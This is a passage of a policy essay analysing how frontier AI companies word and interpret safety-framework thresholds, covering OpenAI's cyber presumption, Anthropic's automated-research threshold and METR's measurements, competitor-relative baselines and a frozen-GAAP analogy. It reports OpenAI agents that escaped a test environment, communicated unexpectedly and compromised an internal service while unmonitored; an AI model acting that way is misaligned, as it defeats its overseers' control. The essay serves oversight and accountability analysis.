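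A deadline is the easiest of these for outsiders to check. However, a company without enough evidence may answer "no" just to meet the date. Allowing "we cannot tell" as an answer would avoid this, but the clause would then have to attach a consequence to that answer.

A duty to publish reasons would commit a company to one interpretation of its own wording, and critics could hold it to that interpretation when it assessed the next model. OpenAI already promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but that promise may not cover a model that is never released outside the company. A company can also publish its reasons too late to affect the decision, and a full explanation of a hacking test might help attackers. The company could still identify the disputed phrase and summarise the evidence without describing the security flaws involved.

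The presumption specifies what happens when a company cannot rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold. OpenAI had used one in February, when it applied safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex because it could not rule out High capability. In August, it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, but it tightened security and paused only part of the work. The framework didn't specify what OpenAI should do in that situation, so the company could choose.

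OpenAI has written a stricter rule for its own monitoring. When the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Larkfield could likewise presume that a model has crossed a threshold unless staff establish conclusively, within a set number of weeks, that it hasn't.

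A presumption needs a trigger, or every new model would count as Critical until its developer proved otherwise. The standard of proof must also be realistic. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, so it could never rule out an ability with certainty. Larkfield might instead have to show that specialists with a set amount of time and computing power had failed to get the model to demonstrate the ability.

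Listing triggering events in advance would provide the starting point. The 2023 framework called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major breakthrough. A list for cybersecurity could add an escape from a test environment or an attack on the company's own systems. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach. Its agents communicated in unexpected ways in May, and in early July they compromised an internal software service and caused an outage. Either event could have triggered a review of the models' abilities.

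But an event can't trigger anything until staff notice it. Constantin reported that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that this was because the company had underestimated the model. A list of events also gives the company a reason not to look for them, unless it is required to monitor every model that might cause one. And a review without a deadline can go on indefinitely, so the list works best with one of the other clauses.

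### False alarms and the case for finishing the review

OpenAI's tighter controls show the burdens a false alarm might impose. The company estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watched, and wrote that securing its research had caused "great cost and delays". Restrictions on a released model also affect defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged its limits would prevent some legitimate work on fixing security flaws.

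Whether a precaution is worth its cost depends on how likely the danger is. Suppose a halt would cost Larkfield $50 million, and continuing to develop a model that really was Critical would cause an average of $1 billion in harm. Halting is then worthwhile if the probability that the model is Critical is above 5%, since 5% of $1 billion is $50 million. But if only $200 million of the harm would fall on Larkfield, the company gains from halting only when the probability is above 25%. Between 5% and 25%, a halt would benefit the public but leave the company worse off. A presumption written before the company has a particular model to protect could settle such cases.

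By the same calculation, a narrower pause that cost $10 million and prevented half of the harm would be worthwhile for the public at probabilities above 2%, and for Larkfield above 10%. OpenAI did something similar when it paused the Astra work that lacked strong security and let other work continue. A drafter could require a partial pause as soon as the company cannot rule out that the threshold has been reached, and a full halt if the company has not ruled it out by the deadline.

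OpenAI did not explain in detail why it completed its review before answering the experts, but it had reasonable grounds. Two models had been involved in the breach, and investigators needed to know what each had done. The severity of the exploits was uncertain, and a hasty designation might have been wrong or might have revealed flaws that others had not yet fixed. The review was completed about a month after the breach was publicly disclosed, which is not long for an incident of this kind.

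These reasons justify delaying a final determination but not a provisional one. OpenAI needed only a few days of test results to announce that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and it could have made a similar statement about the research model in July. It would then have had to explain what it was doing with that model while the investigators worked.

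## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, but outsiders could not check the grounds for this. On 10 November 2026, the company told investors that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models and its overall pace of research. A day earlier, it had written that it did not think its newest released model met the threshold.

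The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI development. If each model helps researchers build a stronger successor sooner, other dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. But measuring how fast a company is improving its models is much harder than testing whether a model can do a particular task.

### Four versions

Anthropic has changed the wording several times since March 2025:

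| Version | What meets the threshold | Anthropic's reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two separate thresholds: a model that can do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and growth in "effective compute" of roughly 1,000 times in a year | To clarify which abilities would need more than level 3 protections |
| 3.0, February 2026 | AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, in AI or in other fields that matter to international security | Part of the general rewrite, because the old thresholds had proved ambiguous |
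| 3.1, April 2026 | The same kind of ability, with a revised operational test | To "better reflect our underlying intent" |
| 3.4, July 2026 | AI that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of progress that plausibly owes much to AI and is likely to lead to further acceleration | The wording had not settled whether steady progress could count |

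Anthropic describes the April revisions as "mostly clarificatory" in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), but concedes that the revision to this threshold involved "some substantive changes". The entry doesn't list those changes, so readers have to find them in the redline.

The July entry is more informative. It describes a case Anthropic had considered, in which AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would be without them, but the overall pace stays constant or slows because something else holds it back. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the trend might simply continue without speeding up. It wanted the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which each improvement makes the next one come faster.

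The threshold therefore covers acceleration as well as full automation, and a safety argument has to address both. Anthropic's February Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, partly because the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate it.

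### Twice the rate of progress

To explain the July measure, Anthropic gives an example in which, each year, the computing power used for training triples and better methods make each unit of it three times as effective. Effective compute then grows 3 × 3 = 9 times a year. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 times. Growth of 18 times a year would be twice the growth factor but only about 1.3 times the rate.

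In general, if effective compute normally grows by a factor of *g* each year, growth at *r* times the normal rate is *g*<sup>*r*</sup>.

Version 2.1 used a similar test, but with a fixed period as its baseline. The test was whether the effective compute of the world's most capable model had grown, or would grow, as much in one year as in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated average growth at about 35-fold a year, so two years' growth would be about 35 × 35, or 1,225-fold, which it rounded to 1,000.

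If normal growth were 9-fold a year, 1,000-fold growth would be more than three years of normal growth. A year of 81-fold growth, equal to two normal years, would satisfy the July test for pace but fall far short of the March 2025 one. This doesn't prove that Anthropic lowered the threshold, because the 9 is only an illustration and the July version has extra conditions. But the older test gave outsiders a number and fixed dates to use, while the newer one depends on what Anthropic thinks normal progress would have been.

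Anthropic also warns in the policy that doubling the rate of progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explained how large the difference could be. Computing power also contributes to progress, and AI help with research does not speed up the growth of a company's chip supply. In Anthropic's example, if computing power still only triples, better methods would have to supply a 27-fold gain, since 3 × 27 = 81. Because 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, methods would have to improve three times as fast as before.

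Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so discoveries do not speed up in proportion to researchers' productivity. In Cotra's simple model, researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally, so making researchers four times as productive only doubles the rate at which they improve methods. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimated that methods would have to improve two to three times as fast, which would require researchers to become four to nine times as productive. The required increase in productivity might now be about tenfold, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

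In the same model, doubling researchers' productivity would make methods improve only about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of 2). With computing power growing as before, overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast. A developer could therefore truthfully report that AI had doubled its researchers' output and still be far from the threshold.

### How the qualifiers move the result

The July test for acceleration has several qualifiers, some of which make the threshold easier to meet and others harder.

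Anthropic can meet the threshold by either observing or expecting a doubling. This is easier to meet than a threshold that requires an observed doubling, and it allows a warning before progress speeds up. But the policy doesn't say how soon the company must expect the doubling or how confident it must be. One official might apply the threshold when a doubling is more likely than not within six months, and another when it is almost certain within three years.

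The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Suppose Larkfield would expect 9-fold growth without AI but once achieved 15-fold growth over three generations. Doubling the rate squares the growth factor, so Larkfield has to reach 15 × 15 = 225-fold growth, because 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth would double only the lower baseline.

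The second baseline also excludes the steady progress that worried Anthropic in July. If Larkfield's growth would have slowed to 3 times a year without AI but stays at 9 times with it, AI has doubled the expected rate, because two years of growth at 3 times a year would give 3 × 3 = 9. But Larkfield is only matching its earlier pace, so it does not meet the threshold.

Someone must also decide when AI's help became "significant". If a fast period in 2025 owed little to AI and lasted three generations, it could set the rate that Anthropic has to double to meet the threshold. If AI had already contributed significantly, that period would not count and the threshold might be lower. The choice of date could therefore change whether Anthropic has met the threshold at the same current pace.

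The cause of the doubling is easier to establish, because it need only be "plausible" that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation rather than to factors such as more staff or computing power. If the threshold required that AI "probably" account for "most" of the doubling, a company unsure of the cause could more easily deny having crossed it. "Substantially" is still vague, and people could disagree over whether a 30% share was enough.

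The last condition makes the threshold harder still to meet, because continuing the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. If a new training method caused one large jump and progress then returned to its old pace, the doubling would not count. A one-time jump and a lasting change can look the same for months, so an honest assessor may have to wait for more models or rely on a forecast.

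The test is also ambiguous about whether progress in "AI aggregate capabilities" means progress in Anthropic's own models or the industry's. This difference mattered when METR measured the acceleration.

### The August report and a factor of 1.97

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, has a section on the changed threshold, so readers could learn that the company was applying a new definition. The report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, including an internal "Model 2". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Model 2 seemed more powerful than the company's best released model.

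In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was significantly speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2 and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

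METR read the private report and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. At that rate, a company would make 1.97 years of normal progress in a year, about eleven days of normal progress short of the threshold. In Anthropic's example, effective compute would grow about 76-fold instead of 81-fold.

"Not yet by a factor of 2" therefore described the estimate accurately, but it gave readers little idea of how close the estimate was to 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. That description is better because nobody could measure the pace precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Anthropic had some reason to conclude that it was below the threshold, since it believed its estimate was probably too high, and it could have published that reason alongside the estimate.

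In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it "plausible" that these models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic nevertheless leaned towards thinking they had not. METR objected mainly to how confidently the public report described a close judgement.

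The policy doesn't specify whether a central estimate below 2 is enough to show that the threshold hasn't been met, or whether Anthropic must be reasonably confident that the true figure is below 2. Under the second standard, Anthropic would have had difficulty ruling out the threshold in August.

### How METR measured the acceleration

On 5 November, the same day as its review, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal records and interviewed about fifteen of its employees. They looked at benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and how employees used AI, but did not try the unreleased models.

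METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Not everyone on the team agreed, and METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

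| Method | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out larger choices, such as which models to include and what distribution of task difficulty to assume. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. An assessor could therefore choose a defensible method that put the pace either well below or well above 2.

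Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's index may have understated the company's earlier progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. In either case, a company that had not decided in advance whose models to count could pick the figure it preferred.

Unreleased models helped METR judge whether the change was lasting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argued that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise steady progress. The internal models made a continuing acceleration more likely. But Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later increase look larger than it was.

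METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. An 80% share would easily count as "substantial", but METR called the judgement very uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is relevant to the policy's last condition.

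Staff opinion was weaker evidence. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. This is close to Cotra's estimate of what a doubling would require, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. It had criticised the staff survey in the February report for its small sample and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

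Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study and wrote in a personal capacity, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The published evidence makes this a reasonable view but doesn't settle it. A rate of about twice METR's baseline since October 2025 fits the words "double the rate", but the range of estimates includes much lower figures, and that baseline is not necessarily the fastest rate Anthropic had achieved without AI. Outsiders cannot resolve the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, agreed that AI was speeding up research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

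### Three filings

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It described the threshold in the document that American companies must file before doing so, and then amended that document twice in just over a week. Zinner compared the three versions:

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
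| 2 November | It had in the past failed to identify one until afterwards, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

Each amendment was more candid than the version before. In the first, Anthropic stated that a failure it had previously described as possible had occurred. In the second, it gave its expectations for future models and its "overall rate of progress" as the grounds for its determination, and not its observations of existing models. It also removed the sentence "We have not designated any of our current models as exceeding this threshold".

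In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to being able to replace all of Anthropic's research staff. Zinner points out that the card assesses one model while the filing assesses where the company's research is going, so both can be right despite the apparent contradiction.

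A good reason to count expectations is that benchmark results measure progress from research Anthropic has already finished. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators". If it had waited for a clear doubling in the results, it might have taken precautions only after the dangerous research was done.

But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. The filing does not name the future models or give the amount or timing of the acceleration Anthropic expects from them. METR saw forecasts for future models but could not describe them because of Anthropic's redactions. If Anthropic had forecast the opposite, outsiders would have had just as little evidence to check it against.

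Anthropic deserves credit for declaring the threshold met while the evidence was still disputed, at an awkward time for the company. But it made the declaration in a securities filing, which made the news less prominent, and two days later Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A company can be liable to investors for misleading statements in such a filing, so it has a strong reason to keep the text accurate. That reason would be weaker for a developer not selling shares, and the people a threshold is meant to protect do not usually read securities filings.

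### A duty that depends on a "model"

Under version 3.4, Anthropic must obtain a full external review whenever a Risk Report covers "highly capable" models and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. A model counts as highly capable once Anthropic has concluded that the model itself has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. In November, Anthropic concluded that the company had met the threshold, but it did not name a model that had crossed it.

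On a literal reading, the determination did not trigger the duty. Anthropic had written that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, and Risk Reports cover models that it is already using or has released, so they would not yet cover future models. Another part of the policy supports this reading. Anthropic's commitments about competitors refer to a highly capable model that it has developed "or will imminently develop", so it could have included future models in the rule on external review but did not.

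The argument for the opposite reading is that one of the two ways to meet the threshold depends on the pace of progress across a company's research, not on any single model. If only a model can trigger the review, meeting the threshold this way may never trigger it. Yet Anthropic wrote that the whole threshold "is intended to reflect our definition of *highly capable* models". It would be odd to require an outside review when one model can replace the researchers but not when many models together have doubled the pace of research.

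Anthropic's plan for the threshold leaves the same gap. It lists several steps, including new security research and comprehensive logs of AI development inside the company. It also promises Risk Reports on their progress, which at least one qualified and "disinterested" outside party will review. This promise doesn't mention a highly capable model or the extent of the redactions. But a footnote describes the list as an overview of commitments made elsewhere, not "any separate or additional plans", and the detailed rule on external review does depend on such a model.

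The literal reading fits the text of the detailed rule better, while the broader one fits its purpose. The answer is less certain because Anthropic removed the sentence about current models from the filing. That sentence would have made it clear that the company had not designated any existing model. Anthropic may have removed it only because investors would have found it confusing beside a determination that the threshold had been met.

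Anthropic has not publicly settled the point. It wrote in the filing that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and that further reports would follow. On 19 November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that the company had activated part of its policy. That could mean Anthropic had begun the planned security measures without accepting that external review was now compulsory.

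No deadline has yet required an answer. The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an external review of any report, whether or not a model is highly capable.

Anthropic had already let outsiders review parts of the August report. METR reviewed the section on automated research, and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the section on AI systems that pursue unintended aims. The latter review was based only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but redacted nothing.

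These reviews make it unlikely that Anthropic based its determination on future models to avoid scrutiny. But they do not replace a compulsory review, which must cover every section of the report, and for which Anthropic must ask for public comments within 30 days of the reviewers receiving it. The two voluntary reviews appeared 67 and 83 days after the August report. When the second appeared, Anthropic had already told investors that it might imminently meet the threshold.

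A drafter could close the gap by attaching the review to the determination:

> If Larkfield determines that it has met any part of this threshold, on any ground, it will give its evidence, including any forecasts, to an outside reviewer within thirty days. The reviewer will publish a conclusion.

Under this clause, Anthropic would have had to hand over its evidence by 10 December, without waiting for the next Risk Report or deciding which model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic had already shown METR forecasts for a future model, so although it might object that its forecasts are among its most sensitive secrets, its main concession would be letting the reviewer publish a conclusion about them.

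The clause would also work better if Larkfield defined "expect", for example as a probability above 50% that the doubling will occur within twelve months. The reviewer could then check whether the forecast supported the determination, and everyone could later see whether the forecast was right. Version 3.4 does not specify what happens if an expected doubling does not occur. Larkfield could keep its precautions for the full twelve months and then publish the measured rate beside the forecast. If the two were far apart, it would have to explain the difference before using the same forecasting method again.

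## Thresholds measured against other companies' models

Anthropic's threshold for automated research compares the company's progress with its own past. Other commitments depend on what competitors' models can do or how well competitors protect them. A competitor's model release can change what such a commitment requires, even if nobody edits the text or reads it differently.

Suppose Larkfield's laboratory exam has 100 tasks. The company promises to add safeguards to any model that lets biology graduates complete at least 20 more tasks than they could with the best available tool. This difference is the model's uplift. With Larkfield's new model, the graduates complete 45 tasks:

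| Tasks completed with the best available tool | Tasks completed with Larkfield's model | Uplift | Threshold |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 10 | 45 | 35 | Crossed |
| 30 | 45 | 15 | Not crossed |
| 50 | 45 | −5 | Not crossed |

Larkfield would need safeguards in the first row and could remove them in the second. But a graduate with the model can still complete 45 tasks, so the model is as dangerous as before unless defences have improved.

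Larkfield can also raise the baseline by releasing its own models. Suppose the best tool starts at 10 and the company releases models that score 29, 48 and 67. Each scores 19 more than the previous best, so none crosses the threshold, although graduates can now complete 57 more tasks than at the start. The second model would have crossed it if the baseline had stayed at 10.

### Baselines in the current thresholds

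Four large developers mostly avoid this problem when they define their thresholds. In versions 3.0 and 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind measures the extra harm in its misuse thresholds "relative to a baseline without generative AI", so a rival's chatbot cannot bring a Google model back below the threshold. OpenAI compares the help its models give to would-be makers of biological weapons with the help available from "tools available in 2021", and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline.

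Google DeepMind's baseline excludes generative AI but has no date, so it can still move as search engines and laboratory equipment improve. The company's threshold for accelerating AI research is less stable. A model reaches it when its use has substantially accelerated AI progress "from historical rates". If the pace of progress doubled in 2026 and stayed there, an assessor in 2028 could include the faster years in the historical rate and find no acceleration. One version of OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement avoids this problem by requiring a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024.

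OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity has no such date. It covers a model that "removes existing bottlenecks" to large-scale cyber operations. A developer could argue that once one model has removed a bottleneck, it no longer exists for the next model to remove. OpenAI does not appear to read "existing" this way, since it continued to rate models High after releasing GPT-5.3-Codex.

Meta used to have the most relative wording. Version 1.1 of its framework based thresholds on whether an AI would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, neither would uniquely enable an attack, so neither would cross the threshold. A model released later is also less likely to cross it, because the earlier model already offers the same help.

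Meta's testing had a related weakness. Wccftech, a technology news site, quoted the company as saying that its first tests checked whether "all of these enabling capabilities are present", and that it would investigate further if they were. A model with four of the five abilities needed for an attack might therefore have avoided further investigation, even if a user could get the fifth from another company's tool.

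Version 2 of Meta's framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, mostly replaces "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute". A model now reaches the High threshold if its release could contribute substantially to any of the listed threats, even if another model could do the same. Several of the cybersecurity threats also involve attacks that cost much less or take much less time than would be possible "absent Frontier AI capabilities".

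One part of the Critical threshold still uses the older phrase. A model is Critical if its release could uniquely enable a threat and Meta cannot reduce that risk in the planned release. If a rival released an equivalent model, Meta's model might drop from Critical to High. Meta would still have to reduce the risk before release, but the extra conditions on continuing development would no longer apply. They would remain only if the model met the other part of the definition, which covers dangers during development.

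### How competitors affect the required safeguards

A model can cross a fixed threshold and still need fewer safeguards because of how competitors safeguard their own models. Google DeepMind allows this in two ways. When it assesses the risk remaining after safeguards, it may consider the abilities and safeguards of other public models. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it considers the risk added by its own release "likely low". It may also accept security below the level it recommends if that security matches or exceeds what other developers apply to similar models.

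Suppose Larkfield and an invented competitor, Marlow, both adopt the second rule. If Marlow weakens its security, Larkfield can do the same and cite Marlow as justification, and Marlow can then cite Larkfield. Both would comply at any level of security, as long as their levels matched.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had both provisions. In version 3.1, the company raised its recommended security for dangerous misuse abilities, adding measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, but kept the option to accept weaker security. The recommended levels alone make the policy look stricter, but the security a particular model needs also depends on which other models Google compares it with. The company makes that comparison itself, and the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticised the framework for relying on internal judgement "with limited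 external accountability".

OpenAI has a narrower exception. If another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the exception when OpenAI published this version.

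OpenAI's announcement mentioned only a rival that "releases" such a system. The framework also covers a rival that develops one, so an unreleased model might be enough. OpenAI would find it hard to confirm how well another company protected an unreleased model, and outsiders would find it even harder to check.

The requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits the damage, but perhaps not by much. Suppose Larkfield has the same exception and its safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests, while Marlow's stop 40%. Larkfield could reduce its figure to 50% and still be more protective than Marlow. The main restraint would be that Larkfield itself had to judge that the reduction added little to the overall risk. OpenAI also does not say whether it would restore its safeguards if the rival improved.

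OpenAI can also take competitors into account without using the exception. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, one factor it considers is "the baseline risk from other deployments". The group could conclude that weaker safeguards were sufficient because a rival's model was already available. OpenAI could then describe this as meeting its requirements rather than lowering them, and the duty to acknowledge an adjustment would not apply. Readers might still learn about the comparison, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases. The safest reading for the public is that any reduction justified by a competitor's conduct has to meet the conditions of the exception. OpenAI could write this into the new version it is preparing.

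Since version 3.0, Anthropic's competitor commitments have added to its duties when competitors are careful, whereas its older policy could reduce those duties when competitors were careless. Anthropic describes the commitments as aimed at following its recommendations for the industry when it "can be confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same".

The two approaches differ most when a company does not know what its competitors are doing:

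| What the company knows about its competitors | OpenAI's usual safeguards | Anthropic's commitment to follow its industry recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| They have comparable safeguards | Apply | Applies |
| At least one important competitor does not | OpenAI may lower them, within limits | Does not apply |
| It cannot tell | Apply | Does not apply |

Companies keep many of their security measures secret, so the situation in the last row may be common. OpenAI's wording is better for the public in that case, because uncertainty leaves the safeguards in place. Anthropic's wording also leaves room to dispute which developers are "relevant", which matters because counting one careless company as relevant could release Anthropic from the commitment.

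### The case for measuring only added risk

Companies have a good reason to consider what competitors offer. If anyone can already download a tool that helps graduates complete 50 of Larkfield's tasks, withholding a model that helps them complete 45 may not prevent any attacks. It would still deprive scientists of a useful product, and some of Larkfield's customers might move to a company with weaker safeguards. A company deciding whether to release a model should consider what difference the release will make, which it can't learn from the total danger in the world.

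Google DeepMind similarly argues that its most expensive security measures protect society only if every company with comparable models adopts them, because a thief can steal from whichever company is least secure. Anthropic partly based version 3.0 on the related worry that careful companies would fall behind careless ones.

However, the best score among other companies' models can be a poor guide to what an attacker could get without Larkfield. A competing model may be available only to approved customers, or only with filters that few attackers can defeat, and its developer may soon withdraw it. A fair comparison would use the competing model as attackers can obtain it, with its filters on.

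Even an accurate comparison can lead every company to the same bad decision. Suppose the yearly chance of a biological attack is 1% if nobody offers a dangerous model without safeguards, and 3% if at least one company does. Larkfield and Marlow both do. Larkfield calculates that adding safeguards would leave the chance at 3%, because attackers would use Marlow's model. Marlow makes the same calculation about Larkfield. Both calculations are correct, so neither company adds safeguards. If both did, the chance would fall to 1%.

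In practice, a second unsafe model would probably add some risk, since it might be cheaper or easier to use than the first. The example still shows why the risk each company adds on its own can be a poor basis for a promise that several companies make, because each release can look harmless compared with the last one while the total danger grows.

Companies' commitments can also weaken together. GovAI worried that other companies would use Anthropic's version 3.0 "as an excuse to weaken their commitments". If they did, Anthropic would have less reason to be confident about its competitors, and its own conditional commitments would be less likely to apply.

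A conditional promise can also help companies out of this trap. Larkfield and Marlow could each promise to add safeguards if the other did. Anthropic's approach has this advantage over matching the weakest competitor. But if each company waits to see the other's safeguards first, neither will start. The promises would work better if they took effect on a set date once both companies had signed, and an outside body checked that each had complied.

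### Frozen accounting rules

Loan agreements can have a similar problem when they refer to accounting rules. A loan agreement often contains a covenant, such as the borrower's promise to keep its debt below four times its yearly earnings. The parties usually calculate both figures under GAAP, the generally accepted accounting principles that American companies use. If those principles change, the borrower can break its promise without doing anything differently.

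In 2016, for example, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting rules, decided that companies should show most long leases as liabilities on their balance sheets, starting in 2019 for public companies. Suppose a retailer has debts of $300 million and earnings of $100 million, a ratio of 3. Under the new rules, its shop leases add $150 million in liabilities. If its loan agreement counts them as debt, the ratio rises to 4.5 and the retailer is in default, even though it has not borrowed any more money.

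A "frozen GAAP" clause prevents this by keeping the accounting rules in force when the parties signed, so the retailer's ratio stays at 3. A common softer version follows the current rules until a change affects a covenant and either side asks to renegotiate. The parties then use the old rules until they agree on an amendment, and the borrower typically provides a reconciliation showing how the figures differ under the old and new rules.

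The case for freezing the baseline is stronger for AI thresholds than for loan covenants. An AI company can raise the baseline by releasing its own models, whereas a retailer has little influence over national accounting rules. The public also cannot refuse a change to a safety framework the way a lender can refuse an amendment that would make a covenant too loose.

### Freezing a baseline for AI

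Larkfield could borrow both the fixed date and the reconciliation:

> Larkfield will measure uplift against the tools listed in the appendix, as they existed on 1 January 2024. It will also publish the uplift over the best tool available to the public on the day of the test. Only the first figure will determine whether a model has crossed the threshold. Larkfield may use the second figure to justify lighter safeguards if it names the competing tool and publishes the comparison.

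If the listed tools scored 10, the model that scored 45 would always have an uplift of 35 under the first measure. Once a competitor reached 50, Larkfield would also report an uplift of −5 relative to that competitor. It would have to admit that the model had crossed the threshold, but could still argue that strict safeguards would achieve little. Critics could check whether the competing tool was available and as capable as Larkfield claimed.

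Setting a date for a baseline does not preserve it. Companies withdraw old models, and search engines now include AI-written answers. In a later trial, people working without AI might already have learned laboratory skills from it. Larkfield should therefore measure the baseline once, publish the result and keep copies of the tools where their licences allow it.

Larkfield also needs a way to carry the threshold over when it replaces the exam. Otherwise it could loosen the threshold by choosing a harder exam, without changing the baseline date. With a baseline of 10, the threshold is a score of 30. Larkfield could keep several old models that score about 30 and give them the new exam. If they averaged 22, the new threshold would be 22.

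A frozen baseline will become less useful over time. Eventually almost every new model will cross a threshold based on the tools of 2024, and the result will no longer help the company tell a moderately dangerous model from an extremely dangerous one. Larkfield could keep the old threshold and add a higher one. The clause freezes only the tools available to attackers, so if hospitals get better vaccines or software companies fix flaws faster, the same score may represent less danger than it did in 2024.

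That could be a good reason to change the date or the threshold, but Larkfield should do so by a public amendment that gives the effect in points. Moving the baseline from a year when the best tool scored 10 to a year when the best tool scored 30 would raise the threshold from 30 to 50. The amendment should give both thresholds and name every existing model that would no longer cross the threshold, including the one that scored 45.

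## Authors who reinterpret their own texts: the ABM Treaty and agency rules

A frozen baseline fixes what Larkfield measures its models against, but Larkfield still decides what the rest of its promise means. Governments have a similar power over the treaties they negotiate and the regulations they write. In 1985, the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the thirteen-year-old ABM Treaty. The Senate eventually responded by holding the government to the explanations it gives when seeking approval of a treaty. American judges used to accept almost any plausible reading that an agency gave of its own rules, until the Supreme Court tightened the conditions for this deference in 2019.

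### What the Senate heard in 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972 to limit defences against nuclear missiles. If neither country could block an attack, the threat of retaliation would deter both, and neither would need extra missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. In Article V, reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, both countries promised "not to develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile platforms on land.

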